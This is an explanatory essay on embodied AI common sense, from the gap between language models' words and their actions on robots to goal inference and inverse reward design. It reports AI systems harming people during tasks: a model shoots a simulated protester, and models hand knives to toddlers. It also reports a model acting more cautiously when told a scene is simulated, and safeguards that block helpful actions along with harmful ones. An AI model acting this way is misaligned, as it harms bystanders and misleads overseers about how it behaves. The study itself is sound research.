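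The researchers also replaced the images with written descriptions from another model. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, which suggests they had trouble extracting details from images. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse. Newer models therefore seem to recognise objects fairly well but have trouble working out where they are in relation to the robot.

Opus 4.6 was steering a real four-legged robot through an office, using a crosshair in the middle of the camera image. It correctly identified a small rubbish bin but misjudged its position. The model stated that the bin was left of the crosshair and so out of the way, then walked the robot into it. The robot caught a leg and dragged the bin for a couple of metres.

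Misperception explains the RoboHarm results less well. Astra completed 17 of 19 attempts at the doll task, so it had clearly located the doll. But the instruction only required it to distinguish bread from another object, which a model could do without recognizing that the object looked like a child, so the results don't rule out misperception.

Controlling a robot might also leave a model with less capacity for anything else. In the doll trials that Astra didn't refuse, it made a median of 15 calls and 154 steps, and most of what it processed must have been about positions and movements. If capacity were the problem, more time to reason should help, but Berman and colleagues found that a larger reasoning budget had little effect on most results. Deleting most of the earlier record of a task also did little harm to most models. However, both findings are about whether the robot completed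 its task, and these changes could have a different effect on a model's judgement about whether to do the task.

Results from *RoboDojo*, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks, are some further evidence against this explanation. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that Astra struggled with precise movements but did very well at tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. Astra could still use what it had learned from text while controlling a body.

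A lack of capacity also doesn't easily explain the timing of Fable's refusals. Fable refused the doll task at the first call, before it had controlled anything. It had the same spare capacity at the first call of the other four tasks, but never refused them at that point.

That pattern fits a third explanation, that models learn caution mostly from text and show it mostly in response to text. Anthropic reports that when it trained Claude 4, nearly all of its training environments for harmlessness were chats in which the model had no tools. The company then tried adding tools to these environments, so Fable 5.1, a later model, may have been trained differently. Robocurve's chief executive, Jay Chooi, made a similar point to CNET. Origo quotes him as saying that physical and visual settings differ considerably from what language models were originally optimised for.

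If this explanation is right, a violent word should trigger a refusal more reliably than a danger that appears only in the image. Fable behaved this way, but the only violent word came with the only humanlike target, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

However, training on text doesn't always lead to poor judgement in a body. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) put five models in charge of an armed delivery robot in a simulation. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking a warehouse entrance, then carried on with the delivery. Two Claude models and a later version of Astra never shot anyone. All five are language models, so something more specific than text training must explain the difference.

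The researchers later asked GPT-5.6 to justify shooting the protester. According to a Romanian news report on the experiment, *Cinci modele de inteligență artificială au primit un robot, un colet*, it replied that the shot had escalated the situation unnecessarily and that it should have kept to non-lethal options. This is close to a direct case of good judgement in words after poor judgement in action. But the request to justify the shooting also hinted that something had gone wrong, and the model had no such hint when it fired.

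The same experiment shows that the test itself can affect the result. In a scene where a man was beating a warehouse worker, GPT-5.6 shot the attacker in 7 of 10 runs, but in only 1 of 10 when the researchers told it that the scene was a simulation. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. That single sentence about the setting changed the outcome more than most changes of model would. The model took more care when it had been told the scene wasn't real, perhaps because the notice made it more likely to treat the scene as a test of its behaviour.

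Simulated images may also make people and objects harder to recognise, which would inflate the number of failures. RoboHarm used real cameras and real arms, so poor graphics can't explain its results, although its props raise a similar problem.

No single explanation covers all of this. Misperception probably best explains the knife, but it can't fully explain Fable's denials about the office. Caution tied to text fits the RoboHarm results better than a lack of capacity does. Artefacts of the test could have changed any of these figures, and the experiments so far don't show by how much.

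### An experiment that could tell them apart

A better experiment would change one thing at a time between the text question and full control of the robot. For the scene with the toddler, it could use four conditions:

1. The model reads a description of the scene and answers in words what the robot should do.
2. The model receives the simulator's camera images instead of the description, and again answers in words.
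3. The model receives the same images and acts, using simple commands such as "give the object to the person", which a reliable skill then carries out.
4. The model controls the arm's movements itself.

Let $b_1$ to $b_4$ be the share of runs in each condition in which the model chooses to give the toddler the knife. The total gap between words and action is then

$$b_4 - b_1 = (b_2 - b_1) + (b_3 - b_2) + (b_4 - b_3).$$

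If misperception is the main cause, most of the gap should appear between conditions 1 and 2, when images replace words. If caution is tied to conversation, most of the gap should appear between 2 and 3, when the model stops answering and starts acting. If controlling the robot takes up the model's capacity, most of the gap should appear between 3 and 4.

Suppose the four shares were 2%, 20%, 22% and 30%. Misperception would then account for 18 of the 28 points, the change to acting for 2, and control for 8. With 100 runs in each condition, the 8-point difference would have a standard error of about 6 points, so it could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 runs, the standard error would be about 2 points.

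The researchers would have to count the model's choices separately from the robot's success. A robot arm that drops a knife while carrying it to a toddler has failed at the task, but the model still made a bad choice. *AGENTSAFE*, a benchmark of hazardous instructions for robots, similarly criticises existing tests for scoring mainly the final outcome, which hides whether perception, planning or execution went wrong.

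Control could also make perception worse, for instance if the arm blocks the camera. To check, the researchers could repeat condition 4 and give the model a correct written list of the objects and people and their positions. If the bad choices largely disappeared, the model had been misreading the scene, but if they remained, it was failing to use correct information.

Researchers could measure artefacts by running each condition with and without a notice that the scene is simulated, and by repeating some runs on a real arm with a blunt stand-in for the knife. Testing several wordings of each request would show whether the model was responding to a particular word.

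Finally, the experiment would need scenes in which handing over a knife is right, such as the same kitchen with an adult cook in place of the toddler. Otherwise, a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. This is a realistic concern because *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (2025) found that safeguards reduced a robot's helpful movements as well as its harmful ones.

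## Supplying common-sense knowledge

A robot that knows shelves must hold things off the ground has a reason not to leave five boards on the floor. Developers have tried writing such facts by hand and getting them from language models. Some systems also let the robot look for details that nobody could have supplied in advance, such as whether the toy car on a desk is somebody's finished model.

### Facts written by hand

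The best-known attempt to write common sense down is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984. His team entered general facts and rules in a logical language so that a program could combine them. For example, the program can use "every tree is a plant" and "plants eventually die" to deduce that trees eventually die. After decades of work, Cyc contained millions of statements.

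Even a narrow topic takes a surprising amount of effort. Davis (2008), in *How Does a Box Work?*, studied how people use a box to carry things. A planner can handle this crudely with three actions:

| Action | Conditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Load an object into a box | Both are in the same place, and the box is a box | The object is in the box and no longer has a place of its own |
| Move an object | It is at the starting place | It is at the new place and no longer at the old one |
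| Unload an object from a box | The object is in the box, and the box is at some place | The object is at that place and no longer in the box |

Suppose a cup and a box are in the kitchen, and the robot has to get the cup to the bedroom. The planner's description of the scene changes as follows:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{start:}\quad & \text{at(cup, kitchen)},\ \text{at(box, kitchen)}\\
\text{load:}\quad & \text{in(cup, box)},\ \text{at(box, kitchen)}\\
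\text{move the box:}\quad & \text{in(cup, box)},\ \text{at(box, bedroom)}\\
\text{unload:}\quad & \text{at(cup, bedroom)},\ \text{at(box, bedroom)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The planner correctly infers that the cup ends up in the bedroom, although the robot carried only the box there. But these rules don't cover size or orientation. The planner would infer the same thing about a wardrobe in a shoebox, or about a cup in a box that the robot carries upside down. The rules even allow the robot to load the box into that same box, because the box is always in the same place as itself.

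Exact physics has the opposite problem, since it needs the precise shape and motion of every object. Davis developed a theory between the two. Under this theory, the plan will presumably succeed if the box is substantially larger than its combined contents and the robot carries it within fairly loose limits. The objects can be of any number and shape, and they can topple over on the way as long as they stay inside.

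Common-sense knowledge has an advantage over clauses added to a specification because the same knowledge answers many questions. Davis expected modest extensions to cover a box turned upside down, which drops its contents, and a lid put on too early, which stops the loading. A milk crate works if its holes are smaller than the objects. He also thought that people use much the same knowledge for trays, shelves and drawers.

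The work was laborious, though. Davis had hoped to include unloading, but guaranteeing that the robot could get the objects out again raised new and difficult problems. He admitted that boxes alone would never justify the effort, and he didn't discuss how to implement the reasoning.

Davis, Marcus and Frazier-Logue later worked on a broader theory. In *Commonsense Reasoning about Containers using Radically Incomplete Information*, they wanted to draw conclusions about containers from very little information about the particular case. For example, Marcus (2020) notes in *The Next Decade in AI* that water can leave a kettle with its lid on only through the spout. General axioms about containers could support this conclusion without any rule about kettles. A theorem-proving program verified versions of the proofs, according to the *Appendix* to the containers paper. But *Physical Reasoning in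 an Open World* (2022) reported that nobody had yet built the theory into a working reasoner, and described flexible containers such as string bags as unexplored territory. By contrast, infants of two and a half months already understand that an object can't go into a closed container.

### Which facts matter now

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that even if Lenat's team finished and a robot had every fact that people take for granted, it still wouldn't have common sense. He set out the objection in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and applied it to Cyc in the 1992 edition.

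A list of facts doesn't indicate which ones matter in a given situation. Suppose someone asks the robot for a glass of water, and its list includes the facts that water conducts electricity, ice floats and carpets stain. Conductivity is usually irrelevant to such a request, but it matters a great deal if the person is kneeling at an open socket with a screwdriver. A programmer could add a rule that conductivity matters near open sockets. The robot would then have to pick out that rule from millions of others at the right moment, and a rule for picking rules would have the same problem.

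This resembles Ryle's regress, but Ryle was concerned with applying a rule well and Dreyfus with noticing that the rule is relevant. Dreyfus thought people mostly avoid the problem because their bodies, needs and habits make some things stand out to them before they start to reason.

Some AI researchers share part of this criticism. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) argues that common sense is substantially more than common-sense knowledge. According to the paper, people use common sense when something unusual interrupts a routine, quickly drawing on past experience to explain it or choose what to do next. A program that answers isolated questions about the world never has to do this.

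Cyc's developers made the search much smaller by dividing its statements into contexts called microtheories, so that the program could reason within one topic and ignore the rest. But something still has to choose the context. The glass of water by the open socket belongs under both serving drinks and electrical repairs, and a system can recognize the danger only if it considers both topics together.

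Another reply is that the robot doesn't need a further rule to notice which facts are relevant. A detector that recognises an open socket could directly activate the facts stored with sockets. The regress then stops at a mechanism, just as it did with the sensor that tests whether a board is level. This seems right, but the robot will miss any connection for which nobody built a trigger.

Language models offer a stronger reply to Dreyfus's regress because everything in their input can affect their output. Mentioning the open socket, for example, may be enough to change a model's advice about the water. The regress doesn't apply directly because the model doesn't look up facts in a list and then select the relevant ones. Dreyfus took neural networks more seriously than lists of facts, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do without similar bodies and needs. Experiments are needed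 to find out whether what a model learns about relevance is good enough for a robot.

### SayCan and the useful next step

SayCan was an early system that took a robot's common sense from a language model. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) observed that a language model might respond to a spilled drink by suggesting a vacuum cleaner, even if the room has none or the robot can't use one. SayCan therefore let the model choose only from a fixed set of the robot's skills, such as "find a sponge".

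For each skill $\pi$ with description $\ell_\pi$, SayCan multiplies two estimates and picks the skill with the highest product:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; p(\ell_\pi \mid i)\; p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi).$$

The first is the language model's probability that the description is a sensible next step for the instruction $i$. The second is the chance that the robot will complete the skill from its current state $s$. The robot's software learns to estimate this chance by trial and error. The robot carries out the chosen skill, the system adds the skill's description to the text, and the process repeats until the system chooses "done".

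With invented numbers, the choice after a spill might look like this:

| Skill | Sounds useful | Likely to succeed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

No sponge is in view yet, so the robot sensibly looks for one before it tries to pick one up.

Now suppose the same robot has to turn a board into a shelf. Putting it on the brackets sounds twice as useful as laying it on the floor, but it is much harder:

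$$0.60 \times 0.40 = 0.24 \quad\text{(brackets)}, \qquad 0.30 \times 0.95 = 0.285 \quad\text{(floor)}.$$

The robot puts the board on the floor. The 0.95 is the estimated chance that the board reaches the floor, and the 0.30 measures how well those words continue the instruction. Neither number measures whether the finished shelves would hold anything. A good language model might give the floor only 0.05, and the brackets would then score much higher. But the robot would avoid the mistake only because of that one number, which the model assigns before there is anything built to inspect.

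The formula also assumes that a failed skill makes no progress, but failure can also do harm. If carrying a glass of wine and carrying a sponge are equally useful and equally likely to succeed, SayCan scores them the same, even though only dropping the glass could do harm.

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. Human raters judged its plans correct for 84% of the instructions and its execution successful for 74%. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the estimates of success, only 67% of plans in the mock kitchen were correct. The difference was largest for instructions that depended on the current state of the robot or the room. SayCan planned 64% of those correctly with the estimates and 18% without them.

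The language model caused 65% of the errors. It had trouble with requests such as one for a snack "that isn't an apple", and most failures on long tasks came from stopping too early, for instance after bringing one of two objects. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that when a skill fails, the system may not receive the feedback it needs. Language models have improved greatly since 2022, so these error rates are out of date, but a better model in the same formula would still be scoring the next step.

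### Knowledge learned from tidy rooms

A robot can also learn common sense from examples of how things normally look. *TIDEE* (Sarch, 2023) describes an early tidying robot that existed only in simulation. The robot received no instructions about particular objects and instead learned from simulated rooms that people had arranged neatly. The researchers created messy rooms by applying random forces to the objects.

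TIDEE explores a room until a detector classifies an object as out of place, based on the object's appearance and its relations to other objects, such as "next to" or "supported by". A second network proposes a new location by comparing the room with tidy rooms, and a third suggests where to look for that location. People significantly preferred TIDEE's placements to those of versions with less common-sense knowledge, and found them competitive with human placements.

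The detector was trained on rooms that people had arranged as examples of tidiness and on thrown objects as examples of mess. A remote control on the kitchen floor closely resembles those examples of mess. Pills that someone has left beside the kettle as a reminder also look out of place, but moving them would be a mistake. Users could correct the system, though. When one said that an alarm clock should never be on the desk, further training changed how the detector classified it.

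Knowledge from a model can also make a robot perform worse if the robot relies on it too literally. In *Open-World Law-to-Action* (2026), Claude examined images of simulated kitchens and predicted how parts would behave, including numerical ranges. The robot had to refuse a task if the part was jammed. It succeeded on 57 of 114 tasks when it used Claude's raw ranges, but on 80 when it ignored the numbers. It succeeded on 91 after the researchers calibrated the ranges, so Claude's numbers contained useful information but needed correction.

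*Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (Lindes and Skiker, 2025) proposes a different safeguard. The planned kitchen robot would query a language model for common-sense knowledge, then compare the answer with what it had learned about its own kitchen. If the answer was still uncertain, the robot could check with a person before acting.

### Looking before deciding

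Some of the facts a robot lacks are specific to the room it is in. *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning*, by Kwon, Hu and colleagues, describes a robot that has to tidy a desk with a carefully built Lego sports car on it. A language model can supply the general knowledge that people don't want carefully built Lego cars taken apart. But it can't determine whether the car on this desk is made of Lego, and a bag may hide the car from the robot's camera.

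Their framework gathers the missing information before the robot acts:

1. The system starts with a list of the objects on the surface.
2. A language model considers how each object might need tidying and writes a yes-or-no question, such as whether the car is made of Lego.
3. The language model chooses the most informative of five viewpoints, and the robot takes a close-up from there.
4. A VLM answers the question from the close-up, and the answer becomes part of the description.
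5. After one or more rounds, the language model picks an action from a list of five.

Here, the robot looks at an object to find out its state. A robot can also look around to work out what an unclear request refers to.

The researchers tested the framework on photographs of 308 objects on 70 cluttered surfaces. For a cup, the options included leaving it alone if it was clean, putting it on a coaster if it held a drink, and throwing it away if it was cracked. People judged that about a third of the language model's questions could be answered from the original wide photograph, and about two thirds from the chosen close-up.

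The full framework chose the right action 27.7 points more often than a version that asked no questions. It beat a version that asked questions but used the wide photograph by only 6 points, and one that asked purely factual questions, such as what colour a cup was, by 5 points. Neither of these smaller differences was statistically significant. The paper's headline improvement of 12.9 points is the average of all three, so most of it comes from the comparison with the version that asked no questions. The experiment is good evidence that gathering more information helps, but weak evidence that the language model needs to choose the questions or the viewpoint. A close-up from the front helped the VLM about as much as one from the chosen angle.

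On a real robot arm, the framework beat the three simpler versions by 13.5 to 18 points. That test had only 11 objects, so each object was worth about 9 points. The researchers also gave the framework the location of every object, and it couldn't open a box or push clutter aside to see more.

Sometimes the robot has to try something to learn what it needs. *Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices* (2026) tested whether models could work out how to operate household devices. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of those compared, completed 62.9% of the sub-tasks, but only 12.9% in the smallest possible number of steps. Pressing a wrong button is usually harmless on a lamp, but on an oven it can ruin the cake inside.

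### Choosing a route from "carefully"

Common sense can also influence how a robot does something. A supermarket worker asked to carry a basket "carefully" will avoid walking down a wet aisle or pushing through a queue, even though nobody mentioned either. *Commonsense-Grounded Path Planning from Abstract Instructions* (Endo, Honda and Yonetani, 2026) presents CoRS, a route planner for requests of this kind.

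CoRS first has a vision-language model describe what a camera sees in each part of the building where something is happening. A language model then judges whether a region is worth a detour to avoid, and which of two regions the robot should avoid more. A program sorts these answers into a ranking that also includes the length of the route. An ordinary search algorithm then finds the best route on the map, so the route can't include a corridor that doesn't exist.

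The ranking of what to avoid depends on the instruction. A robot carrying a full tray should prioritize avoiding a wet floor over avoiding a resting person, because a spill would be worse than a little noise. A noisy cleaning robot should do the opposite.

The search compares routes at the highest level of the ranking first and looks at the next level only if they tie. Suppose a wet patch ranks above route length. One route is 20 metres long and crosses 1 metre of wet floor, while the other is 200 metres long and stays dry. Their costs are

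$$(1,\ 20) \quad\text{and}\quad (0,\ 200).$$

The robot takes the second route because 0 is less than 1, and it would do so even if that route were two kilometres long. The language model classifies a region as worth a detour or not without any information about the detour's length. An alternative method in the study gives each region a score from 1 to 5, and the highest score multiplies the distance inside the region by 6. With that score, the short route would have a weighted length of $19 + 6 = 25$, and the robot would cross the wet patch.

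Endo and colleagues compared the planners on 1,350 simulated problems in a supermarket, a restaurant and a hospital. The figures below are averages over the three settings.

| Planner | Matched the reference behaviour | Crossed a region it should never cross | Took a needless detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 37% | 72% | 0% |
| Avoid every region if possible | 44% | 25% | 67% |
| Language model writes the route | 38% | 58% | 17% |
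| Language model picks one of three routes | 60% | 37% | 4% |
| Separate score for each region | 67% | 11% | 52% |
| CoRS | 79% | 2% | 38% |

The regions to avoid under any instruction included those with an infant on the floor or a worker on a ladder. CoRS was clearly the best at keeping away from them, but it took a detour in 38% of the problems where none was needed. It made far fewer needless detours than the method that scores regions separately, but more than the other two methods, mainly because they seldom avoided anything. Endo and colleagues' claim that CoRS makes far fewer needless detours than other planners based on language models therefore holds for only one of the three.

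The results also bear on Dreyfus's objection. In one group of problems, the planner had to determine from the scene alone whether a detour was worthwhile. CoRS matched the reference in 95% of these even when the instruction didn't specify how to move. So the language model could often pick out the relevant fact without a rule for the case.

CoRS depended heavily on the description it received. If a VLM reported a cleaning sign but not the dry tiles under it, CoRS would avoid a safe floor. When the researchers replaced the VLM's descriptions with the texts they had used to create the scenes, matches rose from 79% to 95%, and needless detours fell from 38% to 6%.

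A more capable language model didn't solve this. With Claude Opus 5, CoRS's judgments about which of two regions was worse matched the researchers' more often, but its routes matched the reference routes slightly less often. Opus 5 treated the same dry floor as if it were covered by a film of water too thin to see, and chose a detour twice as long. More reasoning didn't help either, and in one problem it led the robot to avoid a puddle instead of a person crouching beside a fallen cane.

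The researchers decided which routes were right, so a match means agreement with them. All the tests were in simulation. CoRS judges each region only once, before the robot sets off.

### Where people keep the screwdriver

Finding things in somebody else's kitchen is a more direct test of shared expectations. *Break Out the Silverware* (Levi Richter, Mirsky and Glickman, 2025) introduces the Stored Household Item Challenge, in which a system sees a photograph of a kitchen and has to pick the drawer or cabinet that contains a particular item. The main test has 100 item-photograph pairs from 74 real kitchens, and the residents supplied the answers.

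| System or person | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 8% |
| NOAM, the researchers' own system | 23% |
| Three human annotators | 27%, 36% and 38% |

NOAM detects the drawers and cabinets and describes each in words, such as "a narrow cabinet door above the countertop", and a language model then chooses from the list. GPT-4o and Gemini instead had to draw a box around the right container, and an answer counted only if the box overlapped the correct box enough. A model could choose the right drawer and still fail because its box was inaccurate. The random baseline picked from the ready-made list and didn't have to draw a box, so GPT-4o's score of 8% doesn't show that its knowledge of kitchens is barely better than chance.

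The sample is also small. After correction for multiple comparisons, NOAM's 15-point lead over GPT-4o wasn't statistically significant. Its 15-point deficit against the best human annotator wasn't significant either, so the claim that NOAM "approaches human-level results" is rather uncertain.

All of these models are old by now, and the closest newer evidence comes from a different test. In *SceneFunRI*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked models to mark where a hidden object must be, given an instruction such as opening the bedside table to the right of the bed. An answer was correct if the marked area contained the object and covered less than a quarter of the picture. People succeeded 66.4% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash, the best model tested, succeeded 15.2% of the time. Part of the gap may come from the prompts, since asking a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, to reason step by step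 raised its score from 8% to 17%.

For a robot, picking the wrong drawer first may not matter much. If a kitchen has 19 containers, about the average in the household test, a robot that opens them in random order will need ten attempts on average. Even a modest ability to guess would save time, and each empty drawer provides information. Suppose the robot thinks a mug is in the upper cabinet with probability 50%, in a drawer with 30% and in the dishwasher with 20%. It looks into the cabinet, sees 80% of the inside and finds no mug. The cabinet's probability falls to

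$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2} \approx 17\%,$$

and the drawer becomes the best guess at 50%. In *Large-Language-Model-Guided State Estimation for Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning* (2026), a language model makes this kind of revision. It receives the earlier belief, the place the robot inspected, how much of it was visible and what else was there.

### How common is common sense?

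The human scores in the kitchen test are surprisingly low, and the annotators often disagreed with one another. How much they disagreed depended on the item. In the researchers' larger set of kitchen photographs, annotators agreed more about bottle openers and plates than about Tupperware. Levi Richter and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

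Here $P_o$ is how often two annotators agree and $P_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. The result for the main test was 0.372. If chance agreement was about 1 in 19, two annotators chose the same container roughly 40% of the time. That is far more often than chance, but two sensible people would still usually send the robot to different containers.

Kwon and colleagues had a similar problem when they studied tidying. Their annotators agreed 67% of the time on average, and even a person who could see every close-up often chose a different answer from the majority. *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* (2026) includes such differences in its definition of the problem. It represents each person by a set of beliefs, so the same incomplete description can support a conclusion for one person and the opposite conclusion for another.

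Low agreement doesn't mean that common sense is useless to a robot. Let $I_a$ be the set of outcomes that person $a$ would accept. Shared knowledge can rule out anything that lies outside

$$\bigcup_a I_a,$$

the outcomes that at least one person would accept. Five boards on the floor are outside it for anyone who wants shelves to put books on. The fridge is an equally poor place to look for a screwdriver. But many of the remaining outcomes suit some people and not others, and general knowledge can't tell the robot whose home it is in.

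A robot can find out where the screwdriver is kept by opening drawers, but it can't determine from more close-ups whether a mug with a faint tea stain counts as dirty, because that depends on the owner's preferences. Kwon and colleagues added these preferences to eight questions that both their system and a person had answered wrongly in the same way. They report an average improvement in accuracy of 86%.

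## Inferring the purpose behind an incomplete instruction

A robot can't determine from general knowledge which of several sensible results a particular person wants, but that person's words and actions are evidence. The robot can therefore treat an instruction as evidence about the person's goal rather than as the goal itself.

### What speakers leave out

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that conversation works because people assume they are cooperating. He grouped the maxims of a cooperative speaker under four headings: quantity (giving as much information as the exchange needs and no more), quality (saying only what one believes and has grounds for), relation (being relevant) and manner (being clear, brief and orderly). Hearers use these expectations to infer more than the words mean. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example "some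 of the apples are red". Most people take this to mean that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

The maxim of quantity also explains why the request for shelves gave so little detail. A human hearer already knows that shelves go one above another and off the ground, so the speaker doesn't mention it. The psychologist Herbert Clark used the term *common ground* for the knowledge and assumptions that speaker and hearer share, and the more they share, the less they need to say.

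Instructions that use the same verb can omit different amounts of detail. Lindes and Skiker (2025), in *Challenges in Grounding Language in the Real World*, compare several requests to cook. "Cook" alone may just mean switching on a microwave with food already in it. "Cook an egg" leaves open whether to boil, fry, scramble or poach it, and "cook dinner" leaves out nearly every detail.

A robot can sometimes infer the missing part of an instruction from what the person has just been doing. *HandMeThat* (Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2023) gives the example of a woman who takes fruit out of the fridge, puts it on the countertop and asks a robot to hand her "that one on the table", meaning the knife.

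### Bayes' rule for goals

Let $g$ be a possible goal and $e$ the evidence, meaning the instruction and everything relevant that the robot has observed. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each goal after the evidence:

$$P(g \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(e \mid g')\,P(g')}.$$

The *prior* $P(g)$ is how probable the goal $g$ was before seeing the evidence $e$, and the *likelihood* $P(e \mid g)$ is how probable that evidence would be if $g$ were the goal.

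Suppose someone asks a robot to set out five shelves in the living room. The person probably wants somewhere to store things, so storage has a prior of 0.9. But they may want to paint the boards first, which has a prior of 0.1. The robot then sees a dust sheet on the floor and an open tin of paint. If the goal is storage, the chance of finding both is only 0.02, but if it is painting, the chance is 0.6. So

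$$P(\text{painting} \mid e) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.02 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.060}{0.078} \approx 0.77.$$

If the boards are going to be painted, they should lie flat so that the wet paint doesn't run. In that case, the instruction was probably meant to leave the five boards on the floor, and assembling them into shelves would be a mistake.

The likelihoods have to come from common-sense knowledge, and the answer depends heavily on them. If the walls are half painted, that already explains the sheet and the tin, so the chance of finding both might be 0.5 even if the goal is storage. The probability that the goal is painting then drops to about 12%.

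The robot should weigh these probabilities by the time each mistake would waste, which can mean acting on the less probable goal. Suppose that laying the boards flat when the person wanted storage wastes 5 minutes, and building the unit when they wanted to paint wastes 30. If $p$ is the probability of painting, the expected losses are $5(1-p)$ minutes for laying the boards flat and $30p$ for building. Laying them flat is better whenever $p$ is above 1/7, or about 14%. The robot should therefore build at 12% and lay the boards flat at 77%. It should also lay them flat at 20%, even though storage is then four times as likely as painting.

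A person's choice of words can also be evidence of what they want. *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a room with books everywhere and one coat, which is on the sofa with one of the books. A person who could use either says, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" Someone who wanted the coat could have asked for the coat, so "from the sofa" suggests that the person wants the book. If people who want the coat phrase the request this way 10% of the time, people who want that book do so 50% of the time, and both goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the person wants the book is now 83%.

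### A written reward as evidence

Engineers state goals as rewards, which are incomplete for much the same reason. *Inverse reward design*, a method from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, treats the written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations they had in mind, but makes no assumption about other situations.

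Let $\phi(\xi)$ list the features of a course of action $\xi$, such as its length and the amount of grass it crosses. The reward is $w^{\top}\phi(\xi)$, where the weights $w$ set how much each feature counts. The designer writes the weights $\tilde w$ for a training environment $\tilde M$, and $\tilde\phi$ stands for the average features of the behaviour that these weights produce there. The probability that the true weights are $w$ is then

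$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\; P(w).$$

The numerator is large if the behaviour the designer got would be good according to $w$. The term $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up the same quantity over every reward the designer could have written, so a $w$ that rates all behaviour highly has no advantage. $\beta$ represents how good the designer is at writing rewards.

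In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, and her training map has none. No reward she could have written would lead the robot over lava on that map, so the weight on lava cancels out of the formula for inferring what she wants and keeps its prior distribution. The robot therefore can't treat Alice's failure to mention lava as a sign that she doesn't mind it.

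The robot then plans for the worst case among a sample $W$ of plausible weights. In one version, it compares each plan with the behaviour from training:

$$\xi^{*} = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \min_{w \in W}\; w^{\top}\bigl(\phi(\xi) - \tilde\phi\bigr).$$

The method applies to the factory that used a jig to hold shelf units upright. Suppose one feature is 1 for an upright unit and 0 for a unit on its back. In the factory it was always 1, so a designer who cared about it and one who didn't would have written the same reward. Suppose also that the plausible weights for this feature are −5, 0 and 5. In a home without a jig, an upright unit matches training, so it scores 0 under all three weights. A unit on its back differs from training by −1, so it scores 5, 0 or −5. The worst of these is below 0, so the robot stands the unit up, even though no clause in the specification required it.

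Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on small grid maps. Lava covered 5% of each test map and none of the training map. A robot using the method crossed lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when its inputs were 50 raw numbers per square with no label for lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, which misled the literal robot, while the other robot had the harder task of inferring both the likely reward and its own uncertainty from the classifier's output. A stricter planner that assumed the worst case separately at every step was more reliable than one that assumed a single worst case for the whole route.

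Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that would be beneficial. The researchers point out that it would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as the lava. For the same reason, the robot in the home would not lay a unit flat for painting if it had only seen upright ones.

### When the person is also trying to help

The methods described so far treat the person as if they were unaware of the robot. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which the person and the robot both know that the robot is learning. They receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter $\theta$ that only the person knows. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should therefore learn to fetch coffee for that person, not to seek coffee for itself.

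The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, the person can make two items, and the robot can then make either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. If $\theta = 0.52$, a person working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would probably conclude from this that paperclips matter much more and make 90, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot can infer that the two matter about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own items are then worth 0.04 less, but the robot's are worth 3.2 more.

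A person can sometimes give a robot the most information about what she wants by doing nothing. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a cooking version of the game in which the person does best to wait, because picking up an ingredient would be more likely to mislead the robot about which recipe she wants.

An instruction is one of the person's moves in such a game, so the theory supports Grice's idea that listeners should assume a speaker's words were chosen to inform them. But the best pair of strategies depends on both players having agreed on them beforehand and sharing the same prior over rewards, and a person who has just unpacked a household robot has made no such agreement with it.

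### Preferences in the state of a room

A robot can learn something about a person before seeing them say or do anything. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that people have already arranged the places they live in to suit themselves. If Alice sends a robot to a door and forgets to mention the vase on the way, the still-intact vase suggests that she has been walking round it.

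Their algorithm considers every past that could have led to the room's present state $s_0$, and looks for the reward parameters $\theta$ that make this state most likely:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{possible pasts}} p(\text{past ending in } s_0 \mid \theta).$$

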